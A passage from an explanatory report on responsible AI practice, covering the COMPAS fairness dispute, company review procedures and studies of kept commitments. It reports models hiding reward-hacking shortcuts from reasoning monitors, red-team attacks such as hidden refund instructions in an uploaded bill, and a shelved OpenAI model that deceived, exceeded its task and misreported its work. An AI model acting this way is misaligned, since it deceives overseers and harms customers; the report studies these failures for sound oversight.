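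"Selection" here means getting the higher-risk label, so a false positive is a person who did not reoffend but may have stayed in jail because of the score. The table gives the results for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants, with the first row calculated from ProPublica's counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled higher risk (selection rate) | 59% | 35% |
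| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who reoffended (FNR) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the two error rates and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that the measure that mattered was precision, which was similar for both groups. Flores and colleagues, a separate group of critics, checked calibration and found that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. Each side's figures were broadly correct, and ProPublica's own tables included the precision figures that Northpointe relied on.

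Chouldechova showed with a proof how both could be right. In these data 51% of black defendants reoffended, against 39% of white defendants, so a score with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal error rates. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cutoff too low by counting medium scores as higher risk. Chouldechova found that large gaps remained at a cutoff of 7, and ProPublica found that when it counted only the highest band, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high risk.

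The right fairness measure here depends largely on what a high score leads to. Chouldechova considered a hypothetical policy under which high-risk defendants get the maximum sentence and low-risk defendants the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average sentences is then the difference between the maximum and minimum multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, a one-year minimum and a three-year maximum, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about five months longer on average than their white counterparts. If a high score led to help instead, such as a place on a support programme, a false positive would harm the defendant much less, and a false negative might be the more serious error.

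When a score can put people in jail, the error rates deserve more weight than Northpointe gave them, because equal precision does little to help someone held on a false prediction. Equal selection rates would be harder to defend here. Chouldechova considers them well suited to employment or admissions but difficult to justify for predicting crime.

The dispute also depended on what counted as reoffending. ProPublica defined it as a new offence that led to a jail booking within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. This definition measures arrests, which are only a proxy for crime. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the 51% is inflated, and a score that predicts arrests well can look accurate while repeating the bias. ProPublica quoted Canadian researchers who had raised a similar concern about another risk score.

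The data also had ordinary mistakes. ProPublica matched people by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases. Barenstein (*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, 2019) later found an important mistake in the files ProPublica had built to study reoffending within two years. By then, other researchers had used those files to test many definitions of fairness.

A developer in Northpointe's position could sincerely promise a fair score and honestly report that it had kept its promise. A company that chooses its fairness measure after seeing the results has a good chance of finding one it passes, and practitioners who misuse fairness software can do this unintentionally. A fairness promise is worth much more if the company names the measure, the groups and the limit before it runs the test, and explains why that measure suits the decision.

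### When fairness conflicts with other aims

Fairness can also conflict with a responsible AI team's other commitments, such as privacy. For example, an employer cannot compare selection rates without recording applicants' sex and race, which many people would rather keep private. The EEOC guidelines require those records and call for safeguards against their misuse.

Improving one property of a model during training can make others worse. In a study described in Stanford HAI's AI Index, Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers on four face datasets and tried to improve fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness one at a time. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that nobody can identify one person's data from the model, improved privacy on all four datasets. But it made fairness, explainability and accuracy worse, with accuracy falling by up to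 33 percentage points in some configurations. The methods meant to improve fairness worked only on the dataset with the greatest demographic imbalance, and they reduced explainability and robustness on all four. Training on more varied images did best, improving robustness, explainability and accuracy with small losses in privacy and fairness, but no method improved all four properties.

Wasif and colleagues (2025) studied hospitals and other institutions that train a shared model without pooling their records. In a test on brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, stronger privacy protection cut accuracy by 14.8 percentage points. Hospitals with less data were affected most, with a 21.4% rise in missed diagnoses, because the noise added to protect privacy has a larger effect on small datasets. Protecting every patient's privacy therefore made the model worse for patients at some hospitals than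 at others. Two methods based on encryption kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computing power, so in this case more spending on computing could resolve some of the conflict between privacy and fairness.

Cecchini and colleagues (2024) provide weaker evidence. They scored 11 language models for accuracy, robustness and avoidance of toxic text. GPT-4 led on accuracy (0.67 out of 1) and robustness (0.91), while the much smaller Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxicity (0.98). Mistral 7B did well on robustness but scored only 0.39 on avoiding toxicity. The best model therefore depended on the measure, but the models came from different companies and differed in many ways, so the results don't show that improving one property damaged another.

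These studies cover particular tasks and fairly small or old models, so the numbers may not hold for current general-purpose models. They still give a team good reason to rerun its fairness test after every change made for another purpose.

### How a test can mislead

Repeating a test is not enough if training has taught the system to look good on it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives an example. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. A model asked to repair a program might, for example, alter the program's tests so that they always pass.

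Google analysed a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run did not contribute to any released model. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of shortcut-related terms fell by 61% during training. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

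The penalty seems to be why the model stopped mentioning shortcuts. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model mentioned them about as often at the end as at the start. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Google's staff noticed the problem because they examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. The hiring tool could fail in the same way. If its developer penalised it for mentioning career breaks when it explained a rejection, the explanations might soon stop mentioning them while the tool continued to rank people with career breaks lower. The developer would find out only by comparing the rankings.

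## How companies enforce the commitments internally

Large companies usually build tests like these into a series of reviews, which begins when someone proposes a product and ends when the company withdraws it. Suppose a mobile phone company wants to use another firm's general-purpose model to build a chatbot that answers customers' questions and can also change their plans, cancel their contracts or refund them up to £100. Besides misleading customers, this chatbot could cut off a phone or give away money, so the company has to check its actions as well as its answers.

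The table sets out the steps a careful company would take. Small firms merge several of them, and not every company takes them all.

| Step | What goes in | Who decides | What record remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registration and risk rating | Purpose, underlying model, data, powers over accounts | Product team proposes a rating; responsible AI office confirms it | Entry in a register of AI systems |
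| Impact assessment | Possible harms and planned safeguards | Reviewer outside the product team | Signed assessment |
| Testing | Sample conversations and a pass mark | Engineers, against the pass mark | Results for a specific version |
| Red-teaming | A working version and a list of harms to attempt | Red team reports weaknesses; product team chooses fixes | Log of attacks and fixes |
| System card | Test results and known limits | Product team drafts; legal staff approve | The card itself |
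| Release review | All of the above | Named approvers | Decision, reasons and conditions |
| Monitoring | Conversation logs, complaints, refund totals | Operations staff, using preset alarm limits | Alerts and responses |
| Incident response | An alert, complaint or press report | Incident lead | Timeline, cause and repairs |
| Withdrawal | Incident findings, or a plan to replace the product | Product owner, or incident lead in an emergency | Closed register entry and archived logs |

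### Risk rating and impact assessment

The responsible AI office learns that the chatbot exists when it is registered, and the risk rating determines how much scrutiny it gets. A tool that summarises meeting notes might go straight to testing, while one that can cancel contracts should go through every step. But the rating depends on a description written by the product team, which has a reason to understate what the system can do. The team might register a chatbot that only answers questions, then let it issue refunds six months later. The company can require a new rating whenever a system gains a new power, but it may still miss a chatbot that arrives in a routine update to software it already uses.

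In the impact assessment, the team writes down whom the chatbot could harm, how, and what the team will do about it. One entry is a customer whose contract the chatbot cancels by mistake. A less obvious one is a woman whose former partner uses her date of birth and old address to persuade the chatbot to cut off her phone. For each entry, the team names a safeguard, such as requiring a one-time code before any account change, and a person responsible for it. The EU's AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to make a similar assessment.

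The assessment achieves little if the team fills it in after building the chatbot, when the design is expensive to change. It also fails if nobody on the team thinks of the former partner. Call-centre staff probably would, but consulting people outside the team is hard to do well. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners and found that companies have begun to involve users and outside experts but struggle to do so meaningfully. Companies have also adopted more toolkits and guidelines, though many of these do not suit the particular product. Of the studies reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they are better evidence of what staff find difficult than of which procedures work.

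### Testing and red-teaming

Testing measures how the chatbot handles ordinary requests. Engineers might take 2,000 past conversations, work out what should have happened in each, and set a pass mark before trying the chatbot on them. They need to record the exact model and instructions they tested, because the supplier may update the model a week later, and the results would then describe a different product from the one in use.

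Red-teaming tests whether people can deliberately make the chatbot misbehave. Testers might pose as a branch manager, upload a phone bill with hidden text telling the chatbot to issue a refund, or ask for £99 four times in a row. If they start only a week before launch, the product team has time to block the wording of each successful attack but not to fix the underlying weakness.

A model that resists every attack in testing can still fail in use. If 300 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, since at that rate all 300 would fail about 5% of the time. Fraudsters who made 20,000 attempts a month would then succeed about 200 times, and they would also invent attacks that the testers never tried. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new laws on frontier models, makes some allowance for the limits of testing. It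 treats the capability a model shows in one round of testing as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

Developers now automate part of this work. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which covers a model released in September 2026, describes replaying "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing and running new automated attacks. Replaying old attacks shows whether an update has brought back an old weakness, but finding new ones requires new attacks.

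### The system card and the release review

The system card is a document that lists the test results and known limits for people who did not run the tests. For the phone company's chatbot, those readers might be the release reviewers and the call-centre staff who will deal with its mistakes. The card would not help them much if legal staff had cut every awkward result.

A developer can also fail to publish its findings. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI in September of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on the danger of losing control of a model. OpenAI may have made the assessments, but outsiders could not read them.

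At the release review, named people look at the evidence and approve, delay or refuse the release, or approve it with conditions. For the chatbot, they might limit refunds to £20, have an employee confirm each cancellation, and offer the service to only 5% of customers for the first month. The review goes wrong if the reviewers see only a summary by the team that wants to launch, or if the marketing department has already announced a date. Someone also needs to check that the conditions are being followed, or the refund limit may go back up to £100 without anyone noticing.

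When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risks, it records why, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. The phone company might write that cancellations are safe because the customer has to enter a code sent to the phone, but that this would no longer be true if criminals learned to move customers' numbers to their own SIM cards. Staff would then know to watch for this after launch.

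### Monitoring, incidents and withdrawal

Monitoring staff need to watch the right numbers. Customers who talk the chatbot into an undeserved refund will probably give it excellent ratings, so satisfaction scores could rise while the company loses money. An alarm on total refunds per hour would catch the problem, if someone is on duty to respond. Thorough monitoring can also be expensive, so a company under pressure to cut costs might be tempted to monitor less. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the system OpenAI introduced in 2026 adds about 20% to computing costs.

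The phone company also needs a plan for when something goes wrong. In its plan for AI safety incidents, OpenAI first sorts reports by severity, whether they come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Response teams contain the problem and investigate its cause, scope and effects, and OpenAI works out whether the law requires it to notify anyone. At the phone company, the person on call should be able to switch off the chatbot's control over accounts at any hour without the sales director's approval. The chatbot could then keep answering questions while engineers look for the fault.

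Withdrawal is easy to neglect because the product team has usually moved on to other work. The company has to revoke the chatbot's access to accounts, including through any partner's app that still uses it, and keep the logs for customers with unresolved complaints. Without them, a customer may be unable to prove that the chatbot cancelled the contract.

### Who holds power

Product teams have the most day-to-day influence because they control the schedule and know their systems best. A central responsible AI office writes the rules and reviews the riskiest products, but depends on product teams for much of its information. Deng and colleagues found that responsible AI work has become more professional and routine, but many of the people doing it still lack training, and support from their organisations is uneven.

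Legal staff can often stop a product by warning that it would break the law. Their job is to protect the company, which usually but not always protects its customers too. A lawyer might object to a frank impact assessment because it could later be evidence against the company in court. The board of directors can overrule everyone else but sees only the few cases that somebody brings to it.

### What makes a review binding

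Suppose the reviewers want to delay the chatbot by two months, and the head of customer service expects it to save £1 million a month. If the reviewers can only advise, the head of customer service can launch it anyway. A binding review lets the reviewers stop the release until they are satisfied or a named senior executive overrules them in writing.

That authority may not be worth much if the reviewers' pay, promotion and budget depend on the head of customer service. Reviewers also need a way to take a dispute to the board without permission from the executive who overruled them. The people who know most about a defect may be junior engineers outside the review, so the company has to ensure that staff who object don't lose their jobs or career prospects. Managers may still not listen. Staff at OpenAI gave warnings before the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing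 AI models, in 2026.

A strong veto also has drawbacks. Reviewers who are blamed for harmful launches but never for needless delays will tend to reject too many launches. Customers then wait longer for useful products, and product teams learn to describe their systems in ways that avoid review. Clear criteria and a deadline for the reviewers' decision would reduce both problems.

### Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

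Microsoft published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard in June 2022. It turns the company's six principles into 17 goals, each with requirements for product teams. A team has to complete an impact assessment early in development, get it reviewed, and update it at least once a year and before each new stage of release.

The Standard gives Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI a larger role in "sensitive uses", which are systems that could affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Teams have to report these systems to the office, which can add requirements for each case. The phone company's chatbot could qualify, though this may not be obvious, because cutting off someone's phone could lead to injury if they needed to call an ambulance.

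When Microsoft published the Standard, it also announced that it would retire features it already sold in its face-analysis service, which were supposed to infer people's emotions, gender and age. It publishes accounts of selected reviews, but outsiders cannot tell from these how often the office asks for a change that the product team does not make.

### OpenAI's release procedure

OpenAI describes its procedure in two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* sets High and Critical thresholds that the company chose itself, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers duties under Californian and EU law. The second document covers smaller disasters than the first, including the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also covers manipulation of public opinion, which is close to the persuasion risks that OpenAI had dropped from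 the *Preparedness Framework*. But OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory and sets no risk tiers for it.

Before release, OpenAI tests its models against preset scores that indicate when a model may have reached a new risk tier. If a model reaches one of these scores, staff consider further evidence, such as results from attacks by human experts or more expensive outside evaluations. The final finding is a "holistic judgment" not decided by any single score. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out the possibility.

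The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, then reviews the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving the release, testing further or strengthening protections, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. A board committee oversees the process, and OpenAI announced in September 2024 that this committee could delay a release.

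On paper, the advisory group cannot stop a release, and the decision belongs to executives who are also responsible for the company's revenue. The board committee is a stronger check, but only if someone tells it about the disagreements. OpenAI says only that it "may" consult outside experts.

Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company now wants some reviews to happen much earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It aspires for this documentation to amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument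 about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

Reviewing a model before the release stage makes sense if the model can take actions. A release review protects customers, but it comes too late if a model has already escaped its test environment or broken into another organisation's computers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, therefore sets out separate safeguards for research, use inside the company and release to the public.

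### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

A company without its own procedure can start from an outside template. The two most used are the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published that December. OpenAI lists both among the influences on its Frontier Governance Framework.

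NIST divides the work into four functions. "Govern" supports the other three and covers policies, roles and responsibility, including who can approve the chatbot. Under "map", the company describes the chatbot's purpose and setting and the people it could affect. Under "measure", it tests the chatbot and tracks the risks, with help from people who did not build it. Under "manage", the company decides whether to proceed, deals with the most serious risks first, and prepares to respond to incidents or switch the chatbot off.

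NIST's framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify the companies that use it. Each organisation decides how much risk to accept, so two phone companies could both follow the framework and tolerate very different rates of wrongful cancellation.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, assigned roles, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections through which an organisation governs its use of AI. A company can hire an outside certification body to check that it meets them. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) explain that the certificate covers the organisation's processes, and they compare it with ISO 9001, the quality management standard, which does not specify what any particular product must do. An auditor would check whether the phone company has a procedure for impact assessments and follows it, but would not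 test whether users can talk the chatbot into a refund. A certified company can therefore sell an unsafe chatbot, and the certificate is not enough to show compliance with the EU's rules for high-risk systems.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied a certified start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. They drew 14 requirements from the EU AI Act and asked the development team how to put them into practice. The developers prioritized requirements that helped users or their own work, but saw those meant for verification as box-ticking. Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer, and one small firm cannot represent the industry. Release reviewers and auditors rely on the records these developers valued least, so a company probably has to explain to its engineers who will read those records and why.

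### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the pause as possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model's development specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI added safeguards and released GPT-6 Astra in September. It planned to put an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October.

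On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of a new AI model. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to the summary in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what work it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that the model also showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. With faults like these, the phone company's chatbot could cancel a customer's contract when asked what cancelling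 would cost, then report that it had only looked up the fee.

The decision is good evidence that safety tests can stop a commercially valuable release at OpenAI, even within weeks of its planned date. It also suggests that the company's standard for release covers more than help with weapons or cyberattacks, since the stated faults concerned obedience and honesty. A newer model does not necessarily pass where an older one did. OpenAI had reported in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra was better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. But outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was worse at this than GPT-6 Astra or faced a stricter test.

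OpenAI's public statements leave out most of what a release review would record, including the scores, the pass mark, who argued for and against release, whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the decision, and whether the board played any part. Commercial motives could have contributed too, since OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra and could skip an update more easily than usual. OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had accessed US and Australian government websites in ways it did not intend, but IANS notes that the reports do not link GPT-6.1 Astra to those incidents.

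A single public refusal is also little evidence of how reliable the process is. From outside, a company that stopped its only unsafe model would look the same as one that stopped one and released nine other unsafe ones. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after a newspaper had reported it, so other refusals may have gone unreported. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026), but the release alone does not show whether or how OpenAI had fixed the faults.

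Outside assessors with access to the company's records could answer some of these questions. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. The company then announced a pilot programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

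Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage an engineer who disagreed with a release decision from speaking to them. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

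## How far companies keep their commitments

OpenAI's shelved model shows that one company's procedure worked at least once. Researchers study how often companies in general keep their promises by interviewing staff, surveying managers, and checking what companies publish. Their findings differ a good deal, partly because each method misses something.

### What staff describe

The review of 161 studies by Deng and colleagues gives the fullest picture from inside companies. They searched for peer-reviewed research published between 2018 and August 2025 on people who work on AI in industry, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They read every paper without using generative AI and grouped the findings into themes.

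The studies show progress. Between 2019 and 2022, many developers told researchers they had not considered fairness relevant to their work. Those who did test for it were often reacting to a public complaint or acting on their own initiative. From about 2023, more developers described set procedures for fairness testing, sometimes starting before anyone had built a model. Companies had also created specialised jobs, such as AI ethics specialist and responsible AI engineer. Documentation, which staff used to write in their own time if at all, now counts towards some people's performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

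But more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give this work lower priority than building and releasing AI. The complaint appears in studies from both 2019 and 2025, so the new jobs and procedures have not ended it.

The review has several limits. Most of the research was done in the United States and Europe, and only nine papers included participants from Asia. Most of the studies also deal with older kinds of machine learning, and the reviewers call for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. People who volunteer for an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so the review could overstate both the activity and the frustration. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, though their findings are unfavorable to the industry. The figure of 120 is a count of papers, so it does not measure what share of companies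 neglect the work.

### What managers say and what companies publish

Managers give a more positive account. In Stanford HAI's survey with the consultancy McKinsey, the share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. Business leaders also rated their organisations' progress on a four-point scale, where level 2 means a company is still building the practices into its work and level 3 means all the necessary practices are in place. The average rose from 2.0 in 2024 to 2.3 in 2025. The typical company in the survey therefore has a policy but has not finished carrying it out. The survey had no respondents from China.

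In the same survey, the share of companies that said they were actively reducing the risk of inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71%. For equity and fairness, the share fell from 29% to 22%, in the same year that many more companies adopted policies. A plausible reason is that inaccurate output harms the company itself, through lost customers and wasted work, whereas an unfair rejection mostly harms the applicant.

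Managers and staff also disagree about what holds the work back. In the survey, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training, and only 14% named a lack of executive support. The people who set a company's priorities are unlikely to name themselves as the obstacle. However, 48% named limited resources or budgets, which executives largely control, so managers and staff may disagree less than it seems.

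Companies tell the public much less. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, examined 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, favouring large ones. Researchers used a language model to find practices in annual reports, policies and web pages, and instructed it to record only those stated explicitly. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

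| Practice that the company reports | Share of companies |
| --- | --- |
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 44% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Any impact assessment of AI | 28% |
| Following at least one formal AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12% |
| A formal register of AI models | 3% |

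The report gives the share of companies following a framework as 13% everywhere except on one page, which gives 28.7%. The text beside that figure says that nearly nine in ten companies name no framework, which is consistent with 13%.

A survey and a search of public documents can give different answers about the same company. Suppose a survey asks the retailer that bought the hiring tool whether it has a responsible AI policy. Its compliance manager says yes, because there is one on the staff website. A researcher who reads the retailer's annual report finds a page on AI strategy but nothing about impact assessments, and counts it among the 72% that report none. The retailer may have assessed the tool carefully and kept the result private on legal advice, or it may never have assessed the tool.

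Surveys tend to overstate what companies do, because managers assess their own companies and companies with little to report may not reply. Studies of public documents tend to understate it, because when a company doesn't mention a practice, researchers have to record that they found no evidence of it. The two samples also contain different kinds of companies. The disclosure study includes many energy companies, only 3% of which name a framework, compared with 27% of information technology companies.

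We therefore cannot tell from the disclosure figures how many companies assess their systems. Comparing the figures with each other is more useful, since they cover the same companies and were produced by the same method. Far more companies publicise a strategy than a rule about who oversees the system, and more than ten times as many publicise a strategy as a register of the models they use. Companies write strategies for the public but keep registers for internal use, which explains some of the gap. But only 15% say they can trace the ethical effects of their systems to a responsible person or organisation, and a company that could do this would have little reason to hide it.

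### What model developers disclose

Companies that develop general-purpose models get closer attention. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 indicators, such as where the training data came from and whether outsiders tested the model before release. As noted earlier, the average score fell from 58 to 40.

Part of that fall comes from a harder test, since the researchers rewrote many indicators, and from the addition of companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, which scored poorly. Companies that write their own reports also tend to score higher. Every company did so in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13.

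The new companies don't fully explain the decline, because several companies that appeared in both years also dropped. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost between two and six. Some companies stopped publishing information they had published before. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model, but it did not in 2025, though it remained one of the more open companies.

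IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. A company can therefore publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business, as IBM has. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that such companies were consistently more open than those selling to consumers. Business customers can ask difficult questions before they sign a contract, and Deng and colleagues cite studies in which work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers asked for it.

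Companies disclose least about their training data, their computing power, and what happens after release, including who uses a model and with what effects. The last gap matters most for responsible AI because outsiders need this information to tell whether a safeguard that passed its tests also worked in use. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found uneven progress in how 13 organisations document these effects. It also warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly have companies disclose information privately. Journalists and rejected applicants cannot see these private disclosures, although regulators can act on them.

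Developers also publish fewer results from safety tests than from tests of ability. Stanford HAI compared the results developers had published for seven leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Almost all of the developers reported scores on the standard tests of mathematics, science and programming. Most results were missing for nine tests of safety and responsibility, such as those for social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of the nine.

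Developers do a lot of testing internally, so a blank may mean only that they did not publish a result. No single fairness score would suit both a hiring tool and a medical one. The lack of a common measure is a weaker excuse for jailbreaks, because the same attacks can be tried on any chatbot. Buyers can quickly compare two models' programming skills, but they have no similar way to compare how easily each can be jailbroken.

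### Scoring the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether companies keep their commitments. It splits the eight commitments made in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no criteria and applies them to all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. A company earned a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024 that it met a criterion.

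The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of 30 points) and Apple lowest with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Scores also differed widely between criteria.

| What the company had to show | Companies that showed it, out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
| Reports which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Shares safety information with other companies | 9 |
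| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Red-teams for every risk that the commitment names | 2 |
| Gives its trust and safety team real resources or authority | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |

The companies did best on commitments that also help sell their products, such as reporting what a model can do. They did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. The average score there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have a good reason to keep quiet about security, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each found something they could safely publish.

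The scores are rough. They exclude anything companies did in private, and apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish their evidence. Some scores are also generous. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they do not make any. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of the points, which Wang and colleagues partly blame on the vague wording of the commitments.

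The study also cannot show that the promises changed what companies did. A company that was already red-teaming its models before July 2023 gets the same point as one that started because it had signed.

Eight of the 20 companies that promised at Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). One of them, the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not published a framework in June 2026.

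That last detail comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the most recent scoring of the large developers. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for governance and accountability was a B, and the institute's summary shows that four companies got an F in that category.

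These grades cover safety in general, so they do not update the White House scores. The index's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. This would not show up in a score for kept promises, because a company that withdraws a pledge before having to act on it has not broken it.

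The institute campaigns for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and Axios points out that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises developers who release their models openly and let customers add their own controls. Four companies, including Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey, which may have lowered their grades. The difference between a C and a C+ therefore means little. These objections weaken the finding about pause pledges less, because anyone can check it by comparing the old documents with the new ones. The evidence also predates OpenAI's decisions to pause work on Astra in August and to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September, which might have improved the company's grade.

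### Why promises fail

Staff often blame a lack of time. In the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, the people who test for bias or privacy problems usually have to work within the product team's schedule and budget. Several said they had managed only a superficial check and knew what they would have examined with another few weeks. The problem is worse at start-ups, which will not spend months on fairness testing when they may soon run out of money.

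Pay and promotion can also discourage staff from keeping a company's commitments. Suppose the manager of the phone company's chatbot gets a bonus for launching in March. If the chatbot wrongly cancels contracts in September, the cost appears in the customer service budget, and by then the manager may have been promoted. An engineer who asks for a delay is asking colleagues to give up a sure benefit to prevent harm that may not happen. Staff in many of the studies met resistance from senior managers when their work would cost money or delay a launch. Some saw colleagues move to better-funded projects, and others burned out. Incentives can also help. Where documentation became part of people's performance targets, they kept doing it despite the work involved.

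It is often unclear whose job responsible AI is. In the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 21% of organisations gave the main responsibility for AI governance to information security, 19% to risk and compliance, and 17% to a dedicated AI role. Only 5% had nobody in charge, down from 9%. But a security team in charge of AI will naturally look for intruders first, and may not notice that a hiring tool marks down people with career breaks. The problem grows when several companies are involved, because the developer of a general-purpose model and its customers each lack information that the other has.

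A willing employee with enough time may still not know what to do. More than 120 of the papers in the review also report gaps in expertise, even among people whose job is responsible AI. In one study, participants tried to make a model fair to women by deleting the column recording each person's sex. That rarely works, because other details, such as years of part-time work, can reveal much the same information. Generative AI has made the problem worse, because it is much less obvious what to count when a chatbot writes a reference letter than when a ranking tool selects people and a team can count how many are women.

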